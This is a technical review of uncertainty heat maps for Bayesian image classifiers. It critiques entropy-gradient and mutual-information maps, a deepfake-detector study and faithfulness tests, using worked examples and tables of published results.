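The Detection premise has a problem in the case that matters most, because the map is zero everywhere when the classifier is least confident. When two classes have a probability of 0.5 each, the factor $\ln((1-p)/p)$ is zero, and so is every pixel. The same happens when any number of classes are equally likely, because all the $\ln p_k$ are equal and the gradients they multiply add up to zero.

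The map also fades when the classifier is very confident, because the gradient of the probability shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. The following values are for one network and a pixel that raises the cat logit minus the dog logit by 1 per unit of brightness.

| Probability of cat | Entropy | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |
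| 0.51 | 0.693 | 0.250 | −0.010 |
| 0.82 | 0.471 | 0.148 | −0.224 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.010 | −0.045 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 | −0.007 |

The entropy gradient is strongest when the probability is about 0.82. It is more than four times as strong at 0.99 as at 0.51, although the entropy at 0.99 is only a twelfth as large. A brighter map therefore doesn't mean that the classifier is less certain, even if both maps use the same brightness scale. If software scales the brightness of each map separately, the faint map at 0.51 becomes an ordinary saliency map at full brightness.

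Wang and colleagues attribute vanishing uncertainty gradients to the small size of the uncertainty estimates. That fits the confident rows of the table but not the tie, where the entropy is at its maximum. The gradient vanishes there because a tiny change in any direction leaves the entropy almost the same.

A classifier with many classes rarely gives all of them equal probability, but it often splits most of the probability between two. Suppose the probabilities are 0.49 for cat, 0.49 for dog and 0.02 for fox. One pixel shifts probability from dog to cat at a rate of 0.25 per unit of brightness. The entropy gradient at this pixel is zero, because the two logarithms are equal and the two changes cancel. Another pixel takes 0.01 from each of cat and dog and gives 0.02 to fox, so the entropy gradient there is 0.064. The uncertainty map therefore shows the first pixel as black and the second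 as bright, even though only the first changes which of cat and dog is more probable.

Changing the pixels by a larger amount would reveal the ones that the gradient misses. Near a tie between two classes, a change of $\Delta p$ in the probability lowers the entropy by about $2(\Delta p)^2$, whichever class becomes more likely. A map of this decrease would not be blank, but it would rank the pixels by their effect on $p$, as the saliency map does.

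### The map can be brightest where the networks agree

Away from a tie, the entropy gradient isn't zero, but it can still be largest at the wrong pixel. For example, two equally plausible networks might classify a picture of two white pixels, $x_1=x_2=1$. The lead (the cat logit minus the dog logit) is $2x_1+x_2$ for the first network and $2x_1-x_2$ for the second. The leads are therefore 3 and 1, which give "cat" probabilities of 0.953 and 0.731, with an average of 0.842.

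| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient of the lead | 2 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of that gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient of the averaged probability | 0.242 | −0.076 |
| Gradient of the predictive entropy | −0.404 | 0.127 |
| Gradient of the expected entropy | −0.332 | 0.031 |
| Gradient of the mutual information | −0.072 | 0.096 |

The entropy gradient is −1.67 times the gradient of the averaged probability, as the two-class identity requires. Its magnitude is about three times as large at $x_1$ as at $x_2$. Yet both networks give $x_1$ a weight of 2, while $x_2$ counts for "cat" in one network and against it in the other. The standard deviation and the mutual information are both strongest at $x_2$.

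Kose and colleagues introduce uncertainty maps because a saliency map doesn't show how certain a pixel's contribution is. The entropy gradient doesn't show this either, and in the example it ranks the two pixels in the wrong order. The explanation-variance map comes closer to showing it.

We can also test each pixel by making it black. Without $x_1$, the leads are 1 and −1, so the averaged probability falls to 0.5 and the entropy rises from 0.437 to its maximum of 0.693. Without $x_2$, both leads are 2, the entropy falls to 0.365 and the mutual information falls from 0.050 to zero. The brightest pixel on the entropy map, $x_1$, is therefore the source of the classifier's confidence, so it is wrong to read it as a region of low confidence.

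### What the sign adds

Part of this mistake comes from taking absolute values. The entropy gradient is negative at $x_1$, where more brightness would make the classifier more certain, and positive at $x_2$, where more brightness would make it less certain. The signed maps of Perez and colleagues keep this distinction.

Wang and colleagues justify their all-positive maps by arguing that features are always imperfect, so every relevant feature should add to the uncertainty. The pixel $x_1$ is a counterexample because it is relevant but its presence lowers the entropy by 0.256. Readers cannot see this reduction in a map that gives $x_1$ a positive share of the uncertainty.

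Keeping the sign of the gradient doesn't solve the problem either. With two classes, the signed entropy map is the saliency map of the predicted class with its signs reversed, so it shows which small changes would favour that class, but not whether a pixel's present value adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a network's lead is $3x-2$ and the pixel $x$ is white. The lead is 1, the entropy is 0.582 and the entropy gradient is −0.59, so the pixel appears to make the classifier more certain. But its white value actually adds to the uncertainty. If we make the pixel black, the lead becomes −2 and the entropy falls to 0.365, because the classifier is now fairly sure that the picture shows a dog.

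### Mutual information and planted patches

The mutual information is a better candidate for the Detection premise because it isn't a function of the averaged probability alone. With two classes, its gradient is

$$\nabla I=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\ell_s-\bar\ell\big)\nabla p_s,\qquad \ell_s=\ln\frac{p_s}{1-p_s},\qquad \bar\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The map weights each network's probability gradient in proportion to the distance between its log-odds $\ell_s$ and the log-odds $\bar\ell$ of the averaged prediction. If all the networks give the same probability, the map is blank, as it should be for a map of disagreement. Its pattern can also differ from that of the saliency map, so the Difference premise holds for mutual information even with two classes.

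The map still doesn't locate the disagreement reliably. In the two-network example, $x_2$ is the only source of disagreement, but the gradient is only a third stronger at $x_2$ than at $x_1$, because a brighter $x_1$ would make both networks more confident and so bring their probabilities closer together. The map can also be blank when the networks disagree strongly. The two networks with leads of $2x+3$ and $2x-3$ have a mutual information of 0.502 nats at $x=0$, but its gradient there is zero, because a small increase in $x$ makes the first network more confident and the second less confident, and the two effects cancel.

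Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for Detection. In small colour pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of photographed house numbers, they replaced a 10-by-10-pixel patch with the patch from the same position in a training picture. They kept the 200 pictures whose uncertainty rose most, and placed a box the size of the patch where the uncertainty map was brightest on average. The score is the area shared by the box and the patch divided by the total area they cover. The raw gradient of the mutual information scored 0.169 on average and UA-Backprop scored 0.311. Two boxes placed at random in a picture of this size would score about 0.09.

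The gradient therefore contains some information about where the planted cause is. The test doesn't show that this information comes from the uncertainty, because Wang and colleagues didn't try an ordinary saliency map of the predicted class. Such a map may well highlight a mismatched patch too.

The entropy gradient is more useful as a warning about what could happen if the input changed. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* includes a dataset for predicting the wear of a gas turbine on a naval vessel. The temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor never varied in the data. The model learned no effect of either on the wear, but its epistemic uncertainty was highly sensitive to both because it was trained on only one value of each. The paper recommends monitoring such inputs so that they stay where the model's uncertainty is low. High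 sensitivity here means that changing the input would create uncertainty, not that its current value does.

### Whether uncertainty has a location

A planted patch has an obvious location, and restoring the original pixels should remove the uncertainty it caused. The leash and the hand in the photograph that Perez and colleagues use are similar, if removing them makes the classifier confident. But not all uncertainty can be traced to particular parts of an image and removed by changing them.

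Some of a classifier's uncertainty does not come from the image. Suppose a tenth of the "cat" and "dog" labels in the training data were swapped at random. Every plausible network would then learn to give a probability of at most 0.9, however clear the photograph, and the entropy for a perfect picture of a cat would be 0.325 nats. This uncertainty comes from the labels rather than from any pixel, but UA-Backprop would still divide all of it among the pixels, because its pixel values always add up to the total uncertainty.

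Evidence can also be missing from the image. If a photograph is cropped so tightly that it shows only brown fur, the pixels that would identify the animal are outside the frame. Kose and colleagues say that uncertainty maps reveal areas that need additional evidence, and this could be true when the missing evidence would fall inside the frame. For example, a handwritten digit might be a 4 or a 9 depending on whether a stroke closes the top. The pixels in the gap are black, but the entropy gradient can still be large there because it measures the effect of changing a pixel and is not multiplied by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would give those pixels an attribution of zero.

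Drawing a stroke changes many pixels by a lot, but the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* acknowledges that its method considers each variable in isolation. Antorán and colleagues add that in a space with one dimension per pixel, the entropy gradient probably doesn't point towards realistic pictures. Their method, CLUE, changes many pixels together and can draw the missing stroke.

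The hardest case for the Location premise is an image with conflicting evidence that affects every network in the same way. Suppose all the networks give "cat" a lead of $6x_1-6x_2$ over "dog", where $x_1$ belongs to a cat's ear and $x_2$ to a dog's muzzle, and both pixels are white. The probability of "cat" is 0.5 and the mutual information is zero. Making the muzzle black would raise the probability of "cat" to 0.998, and making the ear black would do the same for "dog". Neither pixel is uncertain or misleading on its own, and the uncertainty comes from having both in the same picture.

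Methods that use a reference picture have to choose between the ear and the muzzle. Perez and colleagues compare the original with a confident picture of the same predicted class. If the ear is very slightly brighter than the muzzle, the predicted class is "cat", the reference is a picture without the muzzle, and the muzzle gets almost all the uncertainty. The reverse happens if the muzzle is brighter, so an invisible change to the picture can move almost all the uncertainty from one region to the other. *δ-CLUE* (2021) avoids the choice by returning a set of different changes. If several of them make the classifier confident, the uncertainty can't be assigned to a single region.

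The best defence of the premise is to define the location of uncertainty relative to an alternative picture. Antorán and colleagues ask for the smallest realistic change that would make the classifier certain, which often has a clear answer. The uncertainty can come from the muzzle when the alternative is the same picture without the muzzle, and also from the ear when the alternative is the same picture without the ear. The defence fails for the swapped labels, because no picture makes that classifier assign a probability close to 1, so there is no alternative to compare with.

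Schiller and colleagues still list what makes an uncertainty attribution good as one of the field's open problems. Part of the answer may be to replace captions like "region of low confidence", which readers can't check, with captions that state the comparison, such as "uncertain compared with the same photograph without the leash". Anyone can check that claim by removing the leash and running the classifier again.

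## The three maps compared on a deepfake detector

A deepfake detector is a classifier that separates real pictures of faces from manipulated ones. It is good for comparing heat maps because some manipulation programs change only a known part of the face. In a 2025 workshop paper, Kose and colleagues show side by side an ordinary saliency map, a Bayesian saliency map and an uncertainty map for such a detector.

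### The detector and its maps

The detector is a ResNet18 trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real and manipulated face videos. Kose and colleagues use fakes from five generators, the programs that manipulate the faces. The figure with the three maps shows samples from one of them, Neural Textures, which changes the facial expression of the person in a video. According to *Automated Deepfake Detection* (2021), Neural Textures changes only the mouth region.

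The Bayesian version of the detector uses mean-field variational inference. The Bayesian saliency map is a variant of Grad-CAM. If $\alpha_{k,s}$ is the Grad-CAM weight of feature map $A^k$ in sample $s$, and $q_s$ is that sample's confidence, the map is

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}q_s\,\alpha_{k,s}\Big)A^k\Big)$$

The uncertainty map is the entropy gradient, $\partial H/\partial x_i$.

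Kose and colleagues find that the ordinary saliency map highlights obvious artifacts, the visible traces of manipulation. The Bayesian map shows diffuse blobs in the middle of the face, which they expected because the nose and mouth area contains most of the artifacts. The uncertainty map is bright towards the edge of the face, and they interpret the bright areas as low confidence.

This interpretation would be hard to refute. For Neural Textures, they report uncertainty around the mouth, which the generator changed, and also a "skull-like" pattern on the cheeks and forehead, where there are fewer artifacts. If both altered and unaltered regions are expected to be bright, almost any map would fit. They also describe typical patterns for two other generators, Deepfakes (around the edge of the face) and Face2Face (symmetric), but the figure has no samples from either.

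The comparison is purely visual, with no score for how well any of the maps performs. Visual judgements can be more systematic, as in *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), where three authors independently labelled each saliency map with categories such as eyes, mouth, face boundary and background. A label counted only if at least two of them chose it. They labelled maps for correct and incorrect decisions on both real and fake faces, so they could count how often each label occurred with errors.

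*Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) scores explanations of deepfake detectors. It divides each picture into segments and alters only those that an explanation ranks highest, using changes designed to fool the detector. The better the explanation, the further the detector's accuracy should fall. On Neural Textures pictures, the accuracy was 92.4 per cent before any changes.

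| Explanation method | Accuracy after changing the top segment | After changing the top three |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 57.9% | 19.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| SOBOL | 62.1% | 31.3% |
| SHAP | 68.6% | 34.4% |
| RISE | 78.3% | 51.3% |

Grad-CAM++, a close relative of Grad-CAM, came second when one segment changed and fourth when three did. It found one important region but was worse at finding the next two. A viewer would probably not notice this from a few example pictures.

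### Resolution, cut-offs and the number of classes

The Bayesian map and the uncertainty map explain different quantities and have different resolutions. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell of the Bayesian map covers 32 by 32 pixels. Smoothly enlarging this grid turns two or three bright neighbouring cells into a blob, whatever the network has learned. The uncertainty map uses the entropy gradient, which has a separate value for every pixel, so it can show thin outlines.

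In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out that Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer explains only the final step from features to class scores, while a pixel gradient explains the entire network. To measure the effect of this difference, they placed four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and computed the share of each map's positive values that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A map with the same positive value everywhere would score 0.25.

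Gradient methods applied at the input pixels were almost as likely to put positive values outside the correct photograph as inside it. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the last convolutional layer instead, it did about as well as Grad-CAM on both ResNet18 and VGG11, an 11-layer network. Much of the apparent difference between the methods therefore came from the layer at which they were applied. The contrast between central blobs and a bright outline in the deepfake figure could have the same cause.

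Blurring can reduce the difference. When Rao and colleagues blurred pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps for VGG11 with a wide filter, the maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did. The two methods' scores also became more similar across pictures, with their rank correlation rising from 0.34 to 0.80. On ResNet18, however, blurring helped Integrated Gradients but not the product of gradient and input. They attribute this to batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network that can flip the signs of contributions. Blurring the deepfake detector's uncertainty map would be an easy check, but it might not remove the whole difference.

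Another of their experiments shows that Grad-CAM can mark a region that has no influence on the class score. They put photographs of the same class in two corners of the grid and cut every connection between one of them and the score. Grad-CAM still highlighted both, because it averages the gradient over each feature map and applies the same weight at every position. The Bayesian map also uses this averaging, so a bright cell in the middle of the face shows that the network detected a pattern there, but not necessarily that the pattern influenced the decision at that position. Other methods related to Grad-CAM handle this step differently, and *Position* (2026) warns that they solve different mathematical problems and are not interchangeable.

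Kose and colleagues also used different display cut-offs for the maps, which they chose by experiment. The cut-off was 20 per cent for each saliency map and 10 per cent for the uncertainty map. If a cut-off hides values below that percentage of the maximum, a pixel at 15 per cent of the maximum is visible on the uncertainty map but hidden on the other two. The lower cut-off would then add faint areas to the uncertainty map, perhaps including some of the cheeks and forehead. If the cut-off instead keeps that percentage of the pixels, the uncertainty map shows half as many pixels as each of the others. Either way, the maps would cover different amounts of the face even if their values were identical.

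Kose and colleagues trained some detectors to distinguish two classes (real and fake) and others to distinguish six (real and each of the five generators). They don't specify in the figure's caption which kind it shows. If the detector had two classes, its uncertainty map is the gradient of the averaged probability multiplied by a single number, so using entropy added no new pattern to the map.

### Which detector each map explains

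The ordinary saliency map and the Bayesian map explain two different trained detectors, whose accuracies can differ widely. When Kose and colleagues replaced ordinary networks with Bayesian ones, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 94.08 to 95.32 per cent, but the accuracy of EfficientNet, a more complex network, fell from 99.38 to 90.93 per cent. The Bayesian EfficientNet made about 15 times as many errors as the ordinary one, so a map of the Bayesian version can't explain why the ordinary one was so accurate.

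The two ResNet18 detectors make a fairer comparison because their accuracies are similar. But D'Amour and colleagues found that networks of similar accuracy can depend on different features. If the ordinary map marks an artifact and the Bayesian map doesn't, averaging may have removed it from the map, or the Bayesian detector may never have used it.

The amount of uncertainty to be explained also depends on training settings, such as how widely the weight distributions initially spread around the pretrained weights. When Kose and colleagues raised this setting from 0.1 to 0.5, average predictive uncertainty rose from 0.042 to 0.227 and accuracy fell from 96.72 to 87.79 per cent. The faces were the same, so the extra uncertainty came from the detector.

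An uncertainty map would be a useful warning if uncertainty rose whenever the detector made mistakes. Kose and colleagues tested this on unfamiliar fakes by excluding one generator at a time from training. The table shows the Bayesian ResNet18's results on fakes from the excluded generator.

| Generator left out | Accuracy | Predictive uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 97.75% | 0.074 |
| Face2Face | 91.25% | 0.179 |
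| Neural Textures | 70.92% | 0.252 |
| FaceShifter | 46.75% | 0.246 |
| FaceSwap | 18.25% | 0.193 |

The detector was least uncertain about pictures from the generator it classified most accurately. But it misclassified more than 80 per cent of the FaceSwap pictures and was still less uncertain about them than about the Neural Textures pictures, most of which it got right. When the detector misclassifies a picture with confidence, there is little uncertainty for an uncertainty map to explain.

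Epistemic uncertainty was no better as a warning in a second experiment, which used dropout on Neural Textures. Raising the dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced accuracy from 97.17 to 50.27 per cent, about the same as guessing between two equally common classes, but epistemic uncertainty rose only from 0.026 to 0.030. This could happen if all the dropout passes became equally uninformative, because their outputs would then differ little.

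Hostile edits cut the Bayesian ResNet18's accuracy, averaged over the five generators, from 94.4 to 0.9 per cent. This adds to Feng and colleagues' evidence against the idea that Bayesian averaging protects a classifier from attack. Kose and colleagues report only the accuracy of the attacked detector, so it is unclear whether its uncertainty rose when the attack fooled it, or whether an uncertainty map would have looked any different. They also report accuracy drops above 99 per cent across all detector types, but their table covers only this detector, and for FaceSwap the relative drop was about 97 per cent.

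### Removing parts of the face

Kose and colleagues also investigated the importance of face regions with experiments that, unlike the heat maps, produce numbers. They removed parts of the face from the pictures, trained new detectors on what was left, and compared the accuracies.

However, their description of the numbers they highlight does not match their table. They write that source detection (identifying the generator) for Neural Textures dropped from 95.81 to 91.68 per cent when the training pictures excluded the bottom half of the face. The table lists both figures under real/fake detection, for two different partial faces, so neither is the result for a whole face. The source-detection figures for those partial faces are 88.16 and 73.66 per cent.

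If the 91.68 per cent figure is for faces without a bottom half, as the text implies, the effect on source detection was much larger than the quoted figures suggest. The next table compares the results for these partial faces with those for whole faces, which Kose and colleagues report separately.

| Generator | ResNet18, whole face | ResNet18, partial face | Loss in points | Loss for Bayesian ResNet18 |
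|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 98.58% | 93.58% | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Face2Face | 96.66% | 80.41% | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| FaceShifter | 98.16% | 96.00% | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| FaceSwap | 95.50% | 84.16% | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Neural Textures | 92.66% | 73.66% | 19.0 | 15.2 |

The ordinary network lost 19 points on Neural Textures, which supports the claim that the lower face matters for identifying this generator. But it also lost 16 points on Face2Face, and the Bayesian network lost more on Face2Face than on Neural Textures. Both generators change facial expressions, so the result may reflect this shared feature rather than a signature unique to Neural Textures.

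The region experiments measure how well a new detector can do without part of the face, whereas a map is supposed to describe a detector that already exists. Suppose the mouth and the chin contain the same telltale blur, and a detector uses only the mouth. A new detector trained without the mouth can learn to use the chin and be just as accurate, even though a saliency map of the first detector would correctly mark the mouth. A large drop in accuracy after retraining therefore shows that a region contains information the detector can't get elsewhere, but a small drop doesn't show that the original detector ignored the region.

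Kose and colleagues also conclude from these experiments that uncertainty is highly correlated with accuracy. For source detection on Neural Textures, the most uncertain Bayesian network was indeed the least accurate. But for real/fake detection, accuracy fell from 84.47 to 79.80 per cent between the same two partial faces, while predictive uncertainty also fell slightly, from 0.154 to 0.140.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

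A fair comparison would change one thing at a time. It could take all three maps from the same posterior samples $s$ and the same layer of the network:

$$\nabla p_s(c)\;\longrightarrow\;\nabla\bar p(c)\;\longrightarrow\;\nabla H$$

The first map is the gradient of class $c$'s probability in one sample, the second is the gradient of the averaged probability, and the third is the gradient of the entropy. The first two differ only in the averaging, and the last two only in the quantity explained. Because the choice of a single sample is arbitrary, the comparison should repeat the first map for several samples. It should also use the six-class detector, so that the entropy map could show something the other maps don't. All three maps need the same treatment of signs and colour channels, the same blur and the same cut-off.

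Researchers who prefer the coarser maps could apply Grad-CAM to the probability and the entropy, but they would have to leave out the final ReLU. For a single network with two classes, the entropy map before the ReLU is the map of the predicted class multiplied by a negative number. If two cells have the values 2 and −3 on the class map, the ReLU keeps only the first cell on the class map and only the second on the entropy map. The finished maps would never overlap, so a reader might conclude that the detector looks at one part of the face and is uncertain about another.

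The pictures should be a random selection of real and fake faces from every generator, including ones the detector gets wrong. Rao and colleagues summarise many maps without hand-picking examples. They sort the maps by score, divide them into groups such as the best 2 per cent and the worst 2 per cent, and average the maps within each group. This method would work well for faces, because eyes and mouths can be aligned before averaging.

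Scoring the maps requires knowing where each fake differs from the original, and a general description of the generator may not be enough to show this. *Finding Facial Forgery Artifacts with Parts-Based Detectors* (2021) measured the differences between real and manipulated pictures and found that the chin changes far more with Neural Textures than with other generators. Across generators, the eyes changed most, and the nose and mouth least. A comparison should therefore measure the changed area in each picture rather than assume it is the mouth.

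Even then, a bright cheek isn't necessarily a mistake, because the detector might compare the altered mouth with the unaltered skin around it. Changing a region and running the detector again, without retraining it, would test this. For example, replacing the mouth of a fake with the mouth from the original video would remove the artifacts there. If the saliency map is right about the mouth, the probability of "fake" should fall sharply.

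The claim about the edge of the face is harder to test this way. The cheeks and forehead of a Neural Textures fake should be nearly the same as in the original, so restoring them would change little. Covering them with grey could introduce a new artifact. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) fills the hidden regions with parts of an altered copy of the picture that the detector classifies as real. This mostly improved the four explanation methods tested. But the copy is designed to change the detector's output, so inserting part of it could do so even where the picture itself contained no evidence of forgery. A test should use several kinds of replacement and check that the results agree.

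A detector that receives only one part of the face would provide a control. *Finding Facial Forgery Artifacts with Parts-Based Detectors* trains detectors on single parts such as the nose or chin, so a map that marks anything else must be wrong. The more recent *Segmentation-Guided Spatial Indexing for Generalizable and Explainable Deepfake Detection* sorts the patches of a vision transformer by face region and classifies from the chosen region only. It claims that its mouth model uses only mouth patches to make a decision. This guarantee is weaker because a transformer exchanges information between patches before the selection, so a mouth patch can contain information about the eyes.

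The maps should also outperform simple fixed shapes. Faces are usually centred, so a disc in the middle of the picture might score well as a saliency map, and a ring around the face might look much like the uncertainty maps.

Kose and colleagues plan to build uncertainty maps into detectors that identify which generator made a fake, because they consider the maps informative for this task. They could test this by training one small classifier to name the generator from uncertainty maps alone and another to do so from saliency maps of the same detector. If the classifier trained on uncertainty maps were no more accurate, the patterns Kose and colleagues see in those maps might come from the pictures or from gradients in general rather than from the uncertainty.

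## Tests of whether uncertainty maps are faithful

If a leash makes a cat-and-dog classifier uncertain, removing the leash should make it more certain. The most common test of uncertainty maps applies this idea by blurring pixels a few at a time, from the highest value on the map to the lowest, and computing the classifier's uncertainty after each step. If the map is faithful, the uncertainty should fall early.

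### Blurring the top-ranked pixels

Wang and colleagues used this test to compare UA-Backprop with seven other maps. If $U(x)$ is the uncertainty about the original picture and $U(x_i)$ the uncertainty after blurring its $i$ top-ranked pixels, the score for one picture is the largest relative reduction up to step $t$:

$$\max_{i\le t}\Big(1-\frac{U(x_i)}{U(x)}\Big)$$

They measured uncertainty as the mutual information of a five-network ensemble. They left out aleatoric uncertainty because blurring is likely to increase it. They blurred at most 2 or 5 per cent of the pixels, about 20 or 51 in a CIFAR picture, and reported medians. The table gives the reductions for the 5 per cent limit. Blur IG is a version of Integrated Gradients whose path starts from a blurred copy of the picture.

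| Map of the uncertainty | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average over both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 0.850 | 0.758 | 0.848 | 0.302 | 0.607 |
| Blur IG | 0.515 | 0.896 | 0.971 | 0.318 | 0.581 |
| FullGrad | 0.869 | 0.709 | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.574 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.827 | 0.270 | 0.559 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.779 | 0.735 | 0.800 | 0.255 | 0.558 |
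| Plain gradient | 0.741 | 0.705 | 0.798 | 0.276 | 0.541 |
| δ-CLUE | 0.901 | 0.295 | 0.577 | 0.150 | 0.398 |
| CLUE | 0.874 | 0.352 | 0.628 | 0.148 | 0.394 |

UA-Backprop had the best average but came first in only one of the eight comparisons (CIFAR-100 with the 2 per cent limit). At both limits, FullGrad did better than UA-Backprop on MNIST and Integrated Gradients did better on SVHN, so Wang and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that UA-Backprop consistently outperforms these two methods.

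It is also hard to tell how much of any reduction is due to the map. The score is the largest reduction so far, so later increases don't affect it. If the uncertainty goes to 90, 120, 70 and 150 per cent of its original level, the score after four steps is 0.3. Wang and colleagues also chose, for each picture, whichever of about a hundred blur strengths gave the lowest uncertainty. They tested only the pictures with the highest uncertainty (500 per dataset, or 100 for MNIST), which may well become less uncertain after almost any change. They didn't compare the map with a random order of pixels, which would have shown how large a reduction to expect from these choices alone, or with an ordinary saliency map of the predicted class.

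Mutual information can even fall because the blur has destroyed useful evidence. Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and both give 0.5 after blurring. The mutual information falls from 0.637 to zero, so the map gets a perfect score, although neither network can classify the picture any more.

A faithful map can also score badly. A partly blurred picture looks unlike anything in the training data, so the networks may disagree about it more than about the original, even if the map correctly marked the cause of their original disagreement. Removing evidence can also raise the uncertainty directly. In the earlier example of conflicting evidence, a cat's ear and a dog's muzzle together give "cat" a probability of 0.5. Removing the muzzle lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.017, but then removing the ear as well brings it back to 0.693. Marking both is correct, because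 they cause the conflict, but removing both doesn't lower the entropy overall. Keeping the best result so far helps here because it preserves the 0.017 reached after the first removal.

Wang and colleagues' planted-patch test avoids some of these problems because it compares the map with a known location and doesn't blur anything. UA-Backprop had an overlap score of 0.311, only slightly better than the 0.289 of FullGrad applied to the uncertainty. Its box overlapped the patch by more than half in 26 per cent of pictures, against 23 per cent for FullGrad.

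They also used the maps to train new classifiers. They multiplied the network's features by $1+0.2\,m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the value of the map $M$ at each location, and intended this to strengthen informative regions and suppress misleading ones. Average accuracy across the four datasets rose from 48.8 to 51.4 per cent, with small training sets of 500 to 4,000 pictures. However, a softmax makes the map's values add up to 1, so at most one pixel can have a value above 0.5, and below 0.5 the factor increases with $m$. The method therefore strengthens almost exactly those regions that, according to the map, contribute most to the uncertainty. If this helps, the map probably marks useful parts of the picture rather than misleading ones.

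### Removing pixels marked as missing or conflicting evidence

Jeong and colleagues tested the Uncertainty Activation Map by removing pixels in two orders, highest value first and lowest value first. They replaced the pixels with black in MNIST and with the dataset's average colour in colour pictures. The score is the average drop in belief for the first order minus the average drop for the second. They expected a positive score for the dissonance map. For the vacuity map they expected a negative score, because they thought removing high-vacuity regions would remove uncertainty and so raise belief.

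| Pictures | Vacuity, FullGrad | Vacuity, Integrated Gradients | Vacuity, SHAP | Dissonance, FullGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.57 | +0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| SVHN | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| Imagenette | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.09 | +0.23 |
| Brain scans (Alzheimer's disease) | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.54 | +0.02 |

All the scores have the expected sign, but the vacuity scores are weak evidence that the map explains uncertainty. Jeong and colleagues selected up to 200 correctly classified pictures per class, choosing those with the highest belief, so they tested the map on the pictures the classifier was most certain about. In such a picture one class has nearly all the belief, so ranking the pixels by vacuity amounts to reversing the ranking of an ordinary saliency map, and the negative scores are mostly evidence that the saliency map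 works.

With FullGrad, removing the high-vacuity pixels first lowered belief by an average of 0.13 on MNIST and up to 0.48 on the brain scans. The drop was smaller than in the other order, but the classifier did not become more certain.

The dissonance results for two of the datasets are based on few pictures, since only 5 MNIST pictures and 33 brain scans had any dissonance. A positive score here means that belief fell faster when the high-dissonance pixels were removed first. This indicates that the pixels mattered to the classifier, but not that removing them resolved a conflict between two classes.

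The comparison does not include a competing uncertainty map or a random order. It uses Integrated Gradients and SHAP only to replace FullGrad in the same formulas. Jeong and colleagues conclude that FullGrad is the most reliable basis because its parts add up to the output. However, FullGrad had the weakest average vacuity score across the five datasets (−0.17, compared with −0.22 and −0.23), though these differences are small compared with the variation between datasets.

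### Eight measures for one kind of map

Each group tests its own map differently, so the scores are hard to compare. Schiller and colleagues proposed a common set of eight measures and applied it to the diagonal covariance map. They drew posterior samples with dropout or dropconnect and computed saliency values with LRP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and versions of SHAP and LIME.

They tested the maps on MNIST and on a dataset of wines, for which a network predicts a quality rating from 11 chemical measurements. They trained on each dataset five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the data and evaluating the maps on 100 held-out examples. The table shows the range of average scores. "Gradient methods" here includes LRP.

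| Measure | Wine, gradient methods | Wine, SHAP and LIME | MNIST, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (lower is better) | 1.57 to 1.72 | 2.36 to 2.38 | 3.32 to 4.04 |
| Repeatability, cosine (higher) | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Repeatability, rank correlation (higher) | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.01 to 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Feature flipping (lower) | 0.89 to 1.12 | 0.94 to 1.22 | 0.49 to 0.75 |
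| Relative input stability (lower) | 24 to 46 | 4.5 to 510 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Relative rank improvement (higher) | 0.70 to 0.72 | −2.01 to −0.50 | −0.44 to −0.14 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine (higher) | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.08 to 0.99 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank correlation (higher) | 0.69 to 0.98 | 0.00 to 0.16 | near 1 for most dropconnect maps |

**Complexity** is the entropy of the map after scaling its values to sum to 1. SHAP scored 2.38 on the wine data, close to the maximum of $\ln 11\approx 2.40$, so it spreads the uncertainty almost evenly over the 11 measurements. **Repeatability** compares maps of the same input computed with different random seeds. SHAP and LIME use random sampling, and on the wine data their rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next. Schiller and colleagues had predicted that these two methods would do badly, because random sampling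 violates the assumptions of the covariance method.

**Relative input stability** divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input, for small edits that leave the uncertainty nearly unchanged. SHAP had the best stability on the wine data, even though rerunning it changed the ranking. Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme examples dominated the average, so the average is a poor guide to stability on a typical input.

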